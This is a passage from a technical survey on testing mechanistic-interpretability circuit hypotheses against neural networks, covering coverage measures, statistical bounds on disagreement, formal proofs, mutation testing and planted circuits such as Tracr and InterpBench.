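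Ren and colleagues are more positive about coverage as a measure of diversity. In 44 of 56 cases, coverage ranked 5,000 different texts above collections of slightly altered copies of a few texts. Kim and colleagues had criticised the same design in an earlier study of images, because noisy copies of a few images can still produce varied activations. In their check, copies of 100 randomly chosen images gave nearly the same distribution of activations as the full test set. When all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images, the difference from the full test set was almost 200 times as large.

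Two details of Ren and colleagues' method would cause problems in a circuit test. At low thresholds, the original texts already covered essentially all of BERT's neurons, so new texts could add almost no coverage. They also averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. The heads in the indirect-object circuit act at particular tokens, such as the second "John", and averaging could hide an unusual activation at one of them.

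Other researchers count learned features instead of neurons, using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that become active on at least one prompt. Several dictionaries for the model's earliest layer passed 99 per cent after thousands of prompts. Dictionaries for deeper layers stayed lower, partly because some features almost never become active. Low feature coverage may therefore come from dead dictionary entries rather than a gap in the tests.

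*Less is Enough* (2026) avoids part of this problem by counting only features relevant to the task, listing the ones that no example has activated, and generating data to activate them. The paper uses this method to produce training data. A circuit tester could use a similar list to choose prompts, though this is a proposal.

### Four things a circuit test could cover

The four measures below are also proposals. Each counts how many items on a fixed list the tests have exercised. The count therefore can't fall as the tester adds tests, doesn't depend on their order and has a maximum, as Kim and colleagues recommend.

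**Branches of the hypothesis.** A hypothesis written as code has branches, so the tester can measure its code coverage, a measure with no useful equivalent for the network. Suppose a programmer codes the written account of the IOI task, with separate branches for when discarding the repeated names leaves one name, none, or several. Ordinary IOI sentences always leave one, so even 100,000 of them would leave the other two branches untested. The sentences in which Nainani and colleagues repeated both names would run the branch for none, and the circuit and GPT-2 small gave clearly different margins on them. If the researcher thinks such sentences fall outside the claim's domain, the code should reject them explicitly.

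Some parts of a hypothesis can't be tested just by giving the network a new sentence. Testing the role of the backup name movers, for example, requires disabling the main ones. For a hypothesis written in prose, a tester could adapt the method in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), which measures whether software tests cover the requirements in a prompt. It counts a requirement as covered if emphasising it makes a language model assign the test a higher probability.

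This measure would catch untested claims, but it can't detect a branch missing from the hypothesis. In the earlier bracket example, the hypothesis rejects a string if the numbers of opening and closing brackets are unequal or a bracket closes too early, and accepts it otherwise. The strings "(", ")(" and "()" cover all three branches but don't reveal that the network fails beyond depth four. The evidence on the measure's value comes from ordinary software, where Inozemtseva and Holmes found that low coverage is a useful sign of inadequate testing, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the tests are good.

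**Components left out of the circuit.** An ablated circuit differs from its network only in the values that replace the missing components, so the two outputs can disagree on a sentence only if at least one missing component produces something other than its replacement value. Sentences that make these components unusually active are therefore worth looking for. They might expose components that are dormant on ordinary prompts, such as the ones uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect respond to romantic contexts.

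GPT-2 small has 144 heads, of which 118 are outside the IOI circuit. The tester could choose one number to describe the activity of each of these 118 heads, such as the head's direct effect on the logit difference, and record its range over 10,000 ordinary IOI sentences. Each head would then have two targets, a value above its range and a value below it, for a total of 236.

The result would need a baseline. For any given head, a second sample of 10,000 ordinary sentences has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the first sample's maximum and the same chance of going below its minimum, so it would cover about 118 of the 236 targets without testing anything new. The tester should therefore report how many more targets the new tests cover than a fresh ordinary sample of the same size does.

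Evidence on how useful this would be is indirect and mixed. TensorFuzz, which saves images with unusual activations, did well in its designers' test but badly in DiffChaser's. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that harmless misspellings would reach many of the targets too. A head can also be very active without affecting the answer, so the tester would need to check each case by restoring that head to the circuit and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks.

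The tester can also divide the inputs into groups, or cells, and count the cells that contain enough tests. For example, dividing inputs by 15 IOI templates, two name orders and whether GPT-2 small gets the sentence right gives 60 cells. Dividing the inputs this way would reveal a circuit that fails on one kind of sentence while its average stays high.

Random sampling fills these cells unevenly. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 prompts, so 1,000 random prompts would contain about nine errors, leaving at least 21 of the 30 error cells empty. An average of ten prompts per error cell would take about 34,000 random prompts, and more if some templates rarely cause errors. To reduce the computation, the tester can sort the prompts by running only the network and then run the circuit on a selection from each cell.

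The number of cells grows quickly as the tester adds properties. With 15 templates, two orders, eight objects and eight places, there are 1,920 combinations before dividing by errors. Covering every pair of values, such as each object with each template, takes only 120 well-chosen sentences. Kim and colleagues describe input distribution coverage, a related method for image networks. It uses a generative model to find the properties that vary across inputs, then counts the combinations that the tests include. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with finding faults.

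Cells don't depend on a network's internal structure, so the tester can use the same cells for a circuit, a program and a written account. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when it combines measures of this kind with structural ones.

There is good evidence that the cells differ for circuits. Agreement falls sharply on the network's errors, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* found that many circuits don't transfer between templates, and Miller and colleagues found that the order of the names changes the score. A direct test of the measure would take two sets of inputs of the same size, one that fills every cell and one sampled at random, and compare the disagreements found with each.

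When testing internal states, the tester can record which values of each variable have replaced which others. Suppose a network adds two numbers modulo 113, and the hypothesis is that a particular site holds only the first number. The 163 million combinations of base and source input then fall into 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of old and new values, and the tester can cover every pair. This grouping assumes that the second number makes no difference at that site, which the test should also check, so the tester needs to try each pair with several second numbers.

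The tester should also separately count the swaps that should change the output. In the earlier three-number example, swapping A (whether the first number is greater than 3) changes the predicted answer only if the second number is 3 or less and A differs between the base and the source. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, about 19 per cent of these swaps (0.4 × 0.48) meet both conditions. A similar rule for aviation software requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself.

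Counting swaps would show which descriptions the tests can't tell apart. For example, if two features always occur together, a table of swaps would have an empty cell for one feature without the other. But covering every swap still may not identify a single mechanism. A network that computes XOR has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 combinations of base and source. Many of Méloux and colleagues' mappings passed all 16.

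## What follows when no disagreement is found

If thousands of tests find no disagreement between the network and the hypothesis, either the hypothesis is right or the tests have missed its errors. Coverage describes what the tests exercised, but not how often the two disagree. Statistics can put an upper bound on how common errors are among inputs like the ones tested. Proofs can rule errors out, but so far only for small networks and narrow sets of inputs.

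### The 3/n bound

Suppose the network and the hypothesis disagree on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces. A single test then agrees with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all agree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of seeing no disagreement is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

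After n agreeing tests, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n. That is 3 per cent after 100 tests and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If exactly one of the n tests disagrees, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The bound applies only to the generator's own inputs. In the earlier bracket example, the network fails on strings nested more than four deep. A million agreeing tests on strings of up to eight characters would put the disagreement rate for strings that short below three in a million, but the network would still fail on 41 per cent of well-nested strings of length 20.

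The researcher also has to settle the hypothesis and the tolerance before the tests begin. If the researcher adjusts a program until it matches the network on 1,000 sentences, those matches don't justify a limit of 0.3 per cent on the rate of disagreement, and the researcher needs to test the program on 1,000 new sentences.

A low overall disagreement rate can also hide complete failure on a rare kind of input. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 IOI prompts. A program that always gives the right name disagrees with the network on all 884, but has a 7 per cent chance of agreeing with it on all of 300 random prompts. To show that a hypothesis misses fewer than 10 per cent of the network's errors, the tester needs 29 errors in a row on which the two agree, which takes about 3,300 random prompts.

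### Bounding the size of the gap

An ablated circuit almost never matches its network exactly, so testers often want to know how large the gap gets. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove an upper bound on a high percentile of the KL divergence, such as the value that 99 per cent of tests stay below. They used this bound in their search for the worst IOI sentences.

Let x_p be the true percentile, with p written as a fraction such as 0.99. The tester runs n independent tests, sorts the divergences from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. Proposition 2.1 states that this value is at least x_p with probability

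F(k − 1; n, p),

where F is the chance of getting at most k − 1 successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p.

The formula holds because the value in position k can fall below x_p only if at least k of the n results do. Each result falls below x_p with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. This requires no assumption about the shape of the divergences' distribution.

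| Percentile to bound | Margin ε | Independent tests for 95% confidence | Value to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.01 | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 99th | 0.005 | 1,049 | 6th largest |

The margin makes the bound slightly pessimistic. In the first row, the reported value will usually be close to the 96th percentile. A wider margin requires fewer tests. With ε = 0.04, 59 tests are enough for the 95th percentile, and the tester reports the largest of the 59 divergences. This is the 3/n bound in another form, since 3/59 is about 5 per cent. But the largest divergence may be far above the 95th percentile, so the bound could be too loose to be useful.

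No sample of this kind bounds the maximum divergence. Even if the 99th percentile is low, the remaining 1 per cent of tests could diverge by any amount.

### Why a million pairs can count as a thousand

In their main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made the million pairs from only 1,000 sentences and 1,000 patches, so a sentence that causes trouble with every patch affects 1,000 results.

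Suppose one IOI sentence in 1,000 makes the circuit fail with every patch. If a test pairs 1,000 random sentences with 1,000 patches each, there is a 37 per cent chance that it includes no such sentence and all million pairs agree. A tester who treated the pairs as independent would then report a failure rate below three in a million, although the true rate is one in 1,000. If every pair had used a freshly drawn sentence, about 1,000 of the million would have failed.

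Counting the pairs as 1,000 tests is cautious, because trying many patches provides some extra information. On that count, the bound on the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01 has 91.9 per cent confidence, and the bound on the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 has 93.4 per cent confidence. In the follow-up experiment with matched patches, the researchers drew all million pairs independently. There, a margin of only 0.0005 gives 98.9 per cent confidence for the 95th percentile and near certainty for the higher ones.

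### Estimating the chance of something new

Software testers face the same problem when a fuzzer runs for days without a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology. A biologist sampling insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to an unrecorded species. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program and whether it causes a crash.

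The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new species is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. To see why, pick one of the n inputs at random and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new at that point only if no other input showed the same species, and that is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

A crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input reveals a new path is 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million.

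When tests are independent and none has failed, the 3/n bound gives a tighter limit on the failure rate than Good–Turing does. Good–Turing is more useful for circuits that have already failed some tests, which is the usual situation. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 random sentences, finds 240 disagreements and sorts them into 12 kinds, three of which occurred only once. Good–Turing then puts the chance that the next sentence shows a new kind of disagreement at about 3 in 10,000. Using Good–Turing this way is a proposal, but *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the method as independent of the programming language and the testing objective.

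The estimate needs care when one input can show several species at once, as a prompt does if the species are features active inside a network. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the species are blocks of code. After 99 runs of an imaginary program, four blocks have run exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run enters a long branch for the first time, which raises the number of blocks run exactly once to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

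Their remedy is to count the runs that contain at least one such block, which gives an estimate of 3/100. On eight real programs, the median error of this estimate was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who counts features in a network should likewise count the prompts that contain a feature seen in no other prompt, not the features themselves.

### Why guided search breaks the assumptions

Good–Turing works because each of the inputs was equally likely to come last. That holds for random sampling from a fixed generator, but the fuzzer AFL saves inputs that reach something new and changes them to make later inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the probability of finding a particular error then rises during the run. An estimate based on earlier inputs can therefore be too low.

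Such estimates can be too low, as they were in the libjpeg-turbo run. After ten minutes, AFL had covered 70.5 per cent of the program's statements, and a related ecological formula predicted that coverage would reach 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes. It reached 83.3 per cent, a jump that Böhme attributes to AFL's changing choice of inputs. After 24 hours, another formula implied that AFL could reach about 5,200 paths in total, but it had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

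Such errors may be tolerable in practice. Böhme found that the estimates had fairly low bias across six programs despite the guided search, and improved as the runs went on. The 2021 paper introduces estimators that correct for the bias, and Lee and Böhme report up to ten times less error than Good–Turing on guided fuzzing.

Nobody has checked any of these estimators on a search for disagreements between a circuit and a network. Such a search might run 10,000 tests on small variations of a few sentences, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply either. If it finds no disagreement, the strength of that evidence depends on the search method, as the gap between TensorFuzz and DiffChaser on the same networks showed.

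### When a pass only means too little evidence

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the requirements for a good circuit into three strict, formal statistical tests.

The equivalence test compares the task scores of the circuit and the network on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should outscore the other about half the time. The circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins is outside 40 to 60 per cent.

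The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the network. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full network's, so the circuit fails if the two sets of scores are related.

The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges in the circuit. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges, and measures how much the score changes. Repeating this many times gives a baseline for edges that are presumably useless. The circuit fails if removing one of its own edges changes the score no more than this baseline.

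Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from known programs, so their correct circuits were known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, computing a proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
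| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures show that something outside the IOI circuit still carries information about the task, and that about 20 per cent of the circuit's edges can be removed with little effect on faithfulness. In the greater-than circuit, about 50 per cent can be removed.

A pass is harder to interpret because the equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit is good and reject it only on strong evidence, so a small sample favours the circuit. If a circuit outscores its network on eight prompts out of ten, no valid test at the 5 per cent level can reject equivalence, because a circuit with a true rate of 60 per cent would do this 12 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real fault.

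A circuit can also pass the equivalence test without agreeing with the network. For example, it would pass if it scored 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest, yet a circuit that always scored 0.001 too low would fail, given enough prompts.

A differential tester can start from the opposite assumption, for instance that the circuit disagrees with the network on at least 1 per cent of inputs. Rejecting that assumption at the 5 per cent level takes 299 tests with no disagreement, in line with the 3/n bound. With fewer tests, the assumption stands even if the circuit and the network agree on all of them.

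Two of the looser tests that Shi and colleagues propose do require evidence in the circuit's favour. One checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits are more faithful than random circuits as large as 90 per cent of the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary collections of edges. But a circuit can be much more faithful than a random one and still often disagree with its network.

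### What the available proofs cover

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. The simplest kind is exhaustive testing, which is possible when the domain is small, as with the 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113. For larger domains, Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit stays close to its network throughout a region of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that small changes to the examples used to find a circuit would not change the circuit.

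| Work | What it certifies | Over what | Networks reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Circuit and network give similar outputs | Small regions around chosen images | Image networks with under about 300,000 parameters |
| Gross and colleagues | Minimum accuracy of the network | Every possible input to a toy task | One-layer transformers with about 8,000 parameters |
| Anani and colleagues | The same components stay in the circuit | Small edits to the examples used to find it | ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 small |

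For comparison, GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. Of the three methods, only the one that does not certify agreement has reached it.

### Stacking the network and the circuit

To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues give the verifier the network and the circuit stacked into one model with a shared input.

A small example shows why the shared input helps. Suppose the network computes M(x) = 2x + max(0, x − 0.4) and the circuit omits the second term, so that C(x) = 2x. A test at x = 0.3 finds no difference, because the missing term is zero there. For x between 0.2 and 0.5, M ranges from 0.4 to 1.1 and C from 0.4 to 1.0. A verifier that used only those ranges would have to allow for a difference of 0.7, with M at its highest and C at its lowest. With a shared x, the 2x terms cancel, which proves that the difference is at most 0.1 at every point in the range.

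In a real network, the verifier calculates such limits layer by layer and, when they are too loose, splits the problem into smaller cases. Settling every case exactly can take too long to be practical, so Hadad and colleagues limited most searches to 45 seconds. A search can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

They certify two properties. For a test image x, a radius r and a tolerance δ, these are

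input guarantee: |C(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within r of x

patching guarantee: |C(x, z) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every patch image z within r of x.

In the input guarantee, the circuit and the network both receive the altered image, and the components missing from the circuit are fixed at zero. In the patching guarantee, the circuit's input stays fixed at x, but its missing components take the values they would have on z. The full network runs on z to supply those values, and the researchers calculate its normal output on x beforehand.

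To build a certified circuit, the method starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the guarantee still holds. For the input guarantee, every circuit built this way held throughout its region, compared with fewer than half of the sampled circuits. However, each certified circuit took minutes to build instead of a fraction of a second.

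The results for the patching guarantee are similar. The first two numeric columns give the share of circuits found with ordinary ablation that the verifier could confirm.

| Dataset | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Built with the verifier | Average time with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 2,907 s |
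| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 176 s |

Finding a circuit with ordinary ablation took at most 0.3 seconds on average. The percentages exclude cases that the verifier could not settle in time, which were 31 per cent of CIFAR-10 cases. The certified MNIST circuits had 17 neurons on average, compared with about 20 for the ordinary ones, so the guarantee did not come from keeping more of the network.

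These guarantees are narrow. Each covers one circuit on a group of three images, usually from one class, and allows only tiny changes to them. For MNIST, no pixel value may change by more than 0.01. The patch values come from the same small range of changes, whereas in the IOI tests they came from a different sentence. Hadad and colleagues used only images that the network classified correctly or, for TaxiNet, predicted with a small error. The proofs therefore don't cover the network's mistakes, where the IOI circuits did worst.

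The task quickly gets harder as the region widens. The MNIST network has three layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. With a radius of 0.005, 46 per cent of its sampled circuits passed the input test, and with a radius of 0.05 none did. The certified circuits grew from an average of 14.5 neurons to 28.8. At that size they include most of the network, so they are hardly useful as an explanation of it.

A proof also depends on the oracle. In the main MNIST experiments, the circuit's logit for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the network's, but the other nine logits could differ by any amount. When Hadad and colleagues instead required every logit to stay within 4, the share of sampled circuits that passed fell from 19 to 6 per cent. When they required only that the correct class keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, the share rose to 73 per cent.

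### Proofs that rely on the explanation

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which is few enough to run them all. On average, the networks are right on 99.92 per cent of them.

Running the network on every input proves its accuracy without explaining it. The researchers wanted a proof that took less computation and was based on how the network works. The network's single attention head attends more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

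A proof based on this account can cover many inputs at once. For example, the researchers show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Proofs that need less computation use more of the account, such as the fact that attention to a number depends almost entirely on the number's size.

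| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Best sub-cubic | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The guaranteed accuracy falls because the proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, the opposite of Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which gives the missing parts the values that do the least harm. A shorter proof covers less of the network directly, so it must make more of these worst-case assumptions.

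Among proofs of the same kind and length, the bound was higher for networks whose attention followed the simple explanation more closely, so the bound can serve as a score for the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that researchers could use compact proofs to evaluate mechanistic explanations from any source.

These proofs certify accuracy, which in general differs from agreement with a hypothesis. The two are the same here because the simplest program for the task outputs the largest number and is always right. The cubic proof therefore guarantees that an average network disagrees with that program on at most 4.69 per cent of inputs. The true figure is 0.08 per cent, and sampling would give a much closer limit. Eight disagreements in 10,000 random inputs, for example, would give an upper limit of about 0.14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The proof's limit is certain,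 and the proof succeeds only if the network's weights fit the explanation well enough.

It is unclear whether the method can scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, each simplification caused only a small error. But when they assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The networks they studied also had no MLP layers or layer normalisation. They suggest that larger networks may need arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, and such arguments would no longer be proofs in the same sense.

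### A stable circuit can still be wrong

Replacing a few examples can change which circuit a discovery method finds. To address this, Anani and colleagues run the discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits. For image networks, they typically create each subset by deleting each example with a probability of 60 per cent.

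If d is the chance of deleting an example and τ is the share of subsets that must agree, the result is certified against

log(1.5 − τ) / log d

edits, rounded down. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 the formula gives 1.17, so the certificate covers a single edit. Deleting 99 per cent of the examples each time would raise this to 59 edits, but the discovery method then needs a very large set to begin with. Because the method relies on random subsets, the certificate holds with 99.9 per cent confidence and is not an absolute proof.

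The method works on GPT-2 small because it doesn't require analysing the network's weights. On IOI prompts, the certified circuit and the ordinary EAP-IG circuit were both perfectly accurate, but the certified circuit had 58 per cent fewer edges.

Accuracy here means giving the right answer, and a certified circuit can be right where its network is wrong. On altered prompts from a harder version of the IOI task, GPT-2 small was right 79 per cent of the time and the certified circuit 91 per cent, so their answers must have differed on at least 12 per cent of the prompts. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, ResNet-101 scored 7 per cent and its certified circuits 94 per cent. Each of those circuits was tested only on images of its own class, however, so a circuit that always answered with that class would have scored 100 per cent. Differential testing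 would count most of these improvements over the network as failures of the circuit.

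## Testing the test with planted mechanisms and altered hypotheses

Passing a test supports a hypothesis only if a wrong hypothesis would probably have failed. Causal scrubbing did not meet this condition when it gave the false two-bit hypothesis a perfect score. A tester can look for such weaknesses by running the same test on deliberately wrong hypotheses, or on networks built to use a particular mechanism.

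### Mutation testing

Software engineers check their tests with mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "or" in place of "and". Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a program returns "a and b" and a mutant returns "a or b". If the only test sets both to true, the two versions agree and the mutant survives. A test with a true and b false would kill it, so the engineer can see from the surviving mutant which test to add. Statement coverage guarantees only that a test runs the altered line. To kill the mutant, the test must also produce a different value there and carry that difference through to an output that the oracle checks.

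An equivalent mutant behaves the same as the original program, so no test can kill it. For example, replacing "x > 3" with "x ≥ 4" has no effect if x is a whole number. Engineers leave equivalent mutants out of the score, but identifying them can take a lot of work even in a small program.

Mutation testing assumes that real programs are nearly right, and that tests which catch small faults will also catch larger ones. Accounts of neural networks may not be nearly right. For instance, the clock account of a pizza network differs from the true mechanism by more than one small change. A tester should therefore include complete rival mechanisms among the mutants where any exist.

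### Altering a claimed mechanism

To apply this to a network, the tester alters the hypothesis, leaves the network unchanged, and checks whether the generator and oracle detect the change. For example, under the earlier three-number hypothesis, the network outputs "true" if the first number is greater than 3 (A) or the second number is greater than 3 (B). Suppose this hypothesis is correct and the generator draws random digits from 0 to 9.

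| Change to the hypothesis | Random inputs that expose it | Chance that 20 inputs expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Require both A and B | 48% | Over 99.9% |
| Ignore the second number | 24% | 99.6% |
| Use the third number instead of the second | 19.2% | 98.6% |
| Raise A's threshold from 3 to 4 | 4% | 56% |
| Exchange the sites claimed for A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Write A as "4 or more" | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the 20 inputs expose the first three changes but miss the altered threshold. The tests have killed three of six mutants, a score of 50 per cent, or three of five (60 per cent) without the equivalent "4 or more" version. The threshold mutant is wrong only when the first number is 4 and the second is 3 or less. The tester can add such an input directly, or run 74 random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

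Exchanging the sites of A and B in the hypothesis never changes its output on an ordinary input, so output tests can't detect this alteration. Interchange interventions can, because the altered hypothesis predicts the wrong result for about 27 per cent of random interventions at either site. With these interventions and an input that tests the threshold added, the tests detect all five altered hypotheses.

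Mutants also test the oracle. The correct hypothesis returns "true" on 84 per cent of inputs, and so does the mutant that reads the third number instead of the second. An oracle that compared only these rates would never kill this mutant, although it is wrong on almost a fifth of inputs.

For the IOI circuit, the tester could drop one of the 26 heads or replace it with a head from outside the circuit. The original circuit already disagrees with GPT-2 small on many sentences, so a disagreement alone shouldn't count as a kill. A fairer rule is to run the original and altered circuits on the same sentences, with the same patch inputs, and count a kill if the altered circuit's output is reliably further from the network's.

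*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) uses a paired rule of this kind for faults planted in transformers. It fine-tunes a clean and a faulty copy from each of five random seeds and tests whether the faulty copies do worse. With five pairs and a 5 per cent significance level, a fault counts as killed only if the faulty copy does worse in every pair.

If two roles in the written account were swapped, such as those of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, a test that only ablates the rest of the network would miss the change, because the same heads run either way. A mutation score would reveal this weakness, but as of December 2026 no published work appears to report one for a claimed mechanism.

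### Heads that cover for each other

Dropping a head may also leave the output almost unchanged because another head compensates. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the correct name's logit, and a backup head adds nothing while the name mover is active but 2.8 when it is missing. Dropping the name mover lowers the logit by only 0.2, and dropping the backup changes nothing. With a tolerance of 0.5 logits, both mutants survive. Dropping both heads lowers the logit by 3, so the test kills that mutant.

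Backup heads and redundant paths therefore resemble equivalent mutants, except that the tester can expose them with a further change. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit give 26 single deletions and 325 pairs, which are few enough to test. Edges are harder because there are far more of them. Mueller and colleagues warn that measuring the effect of each edge separately may not predict the effect of removing several.

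A deletion can also go undetected because the tests are weak or because the circuit never needed the component. Shi and colleagues found many unnecessary edges in the IOI circuit with their minimality test. To tell these explanations apart, the tester can delete the component together with its suspected backups, and then try a wider range of sentences.

### Compiling a program into weights

Nobody can be sure that the unaltered hypothesis about an ordinary language model is right. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Tracr* by building the network from the hypothesis. Their compiler, also called Tracr, translates RASP programs into transformer weights.

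One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", it first marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the marking step into an MLP layer and the averaging step into an attention head. To do this, it determines which values each variable can take, assigns the operations to layers in a workable order, and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. This produces a transformer in which the purpose of every active part is known.

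Tracr's networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they have no layer normalisation. Tracr also keeps features separate, whereas trained networks often pack many features into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to use a compressed residual stream. The network for the "x" program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14.

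A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate direction for each position. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed that compression had changed part of the planted mechanism. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

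### Training a network to keep a planted circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted planted circuits in networks that look more natural. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 of them to follow Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified IOI circuit. Before training, they decided which component of the network should carry out each step of the program. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, then repeats three exercises on random pairs of base and source inputs:

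1. Swap a variable in the program and the matching component's activation in the network, and train the network to give the program's new output.
2. Swap the activation of a component outside the planted circuit, and train the network to keep giving the correct output for the base input.
3. Run the network without any swap, and train it to give the correct output.

An earlier version of the method left out the second exercise, so components outside the planned circuit could contribute to the output, which made the answer key wrong. In the 16 main models and the IOI model, swapping any one component outside the circuit changed at most 9 per cent of outputs, and usually none.

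The planted circuit is a much less reliable answer key under zero ablation. In one model, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of outputs. The training stops these components from carrying information that varies between inputs, but they can still supply a constant that the rest of the network depends on. A tester who uses zero ablation could therefore reject the planted circuit even though the network uses it as intended.

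The trained networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary transformers, and they are closer than Tracr networks to ordinary transformers in how a circuit-finding method behaves on them. But they are still tiny, and each does only one task. The IOI model, for example, has six layers with four heads each.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare circuit-finding methods. ACDC recovered the planted edges better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC result beat one from subnetwork probing about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons against circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, while EAP, a simpler gradient method, did badly. EAP's poor result may be partly due to the training, which left the planted networks with very small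 gradients.

Circuits that people found by hand are an uncertain ground truth. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small affect the output more than some inside it. Khan and colleagues tested their agents on 84 small circuits from InterpBench.

### Altered circuits that score better

The closest existing work to mutation testing of circuits is *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which altered four published circuits that people had found by hand and ten planted circuits from InterpBench. It replaced between one component and 75 per cent of each circuit with the same number of components from outside the circuit, using 30 random versions at each level of replacement.

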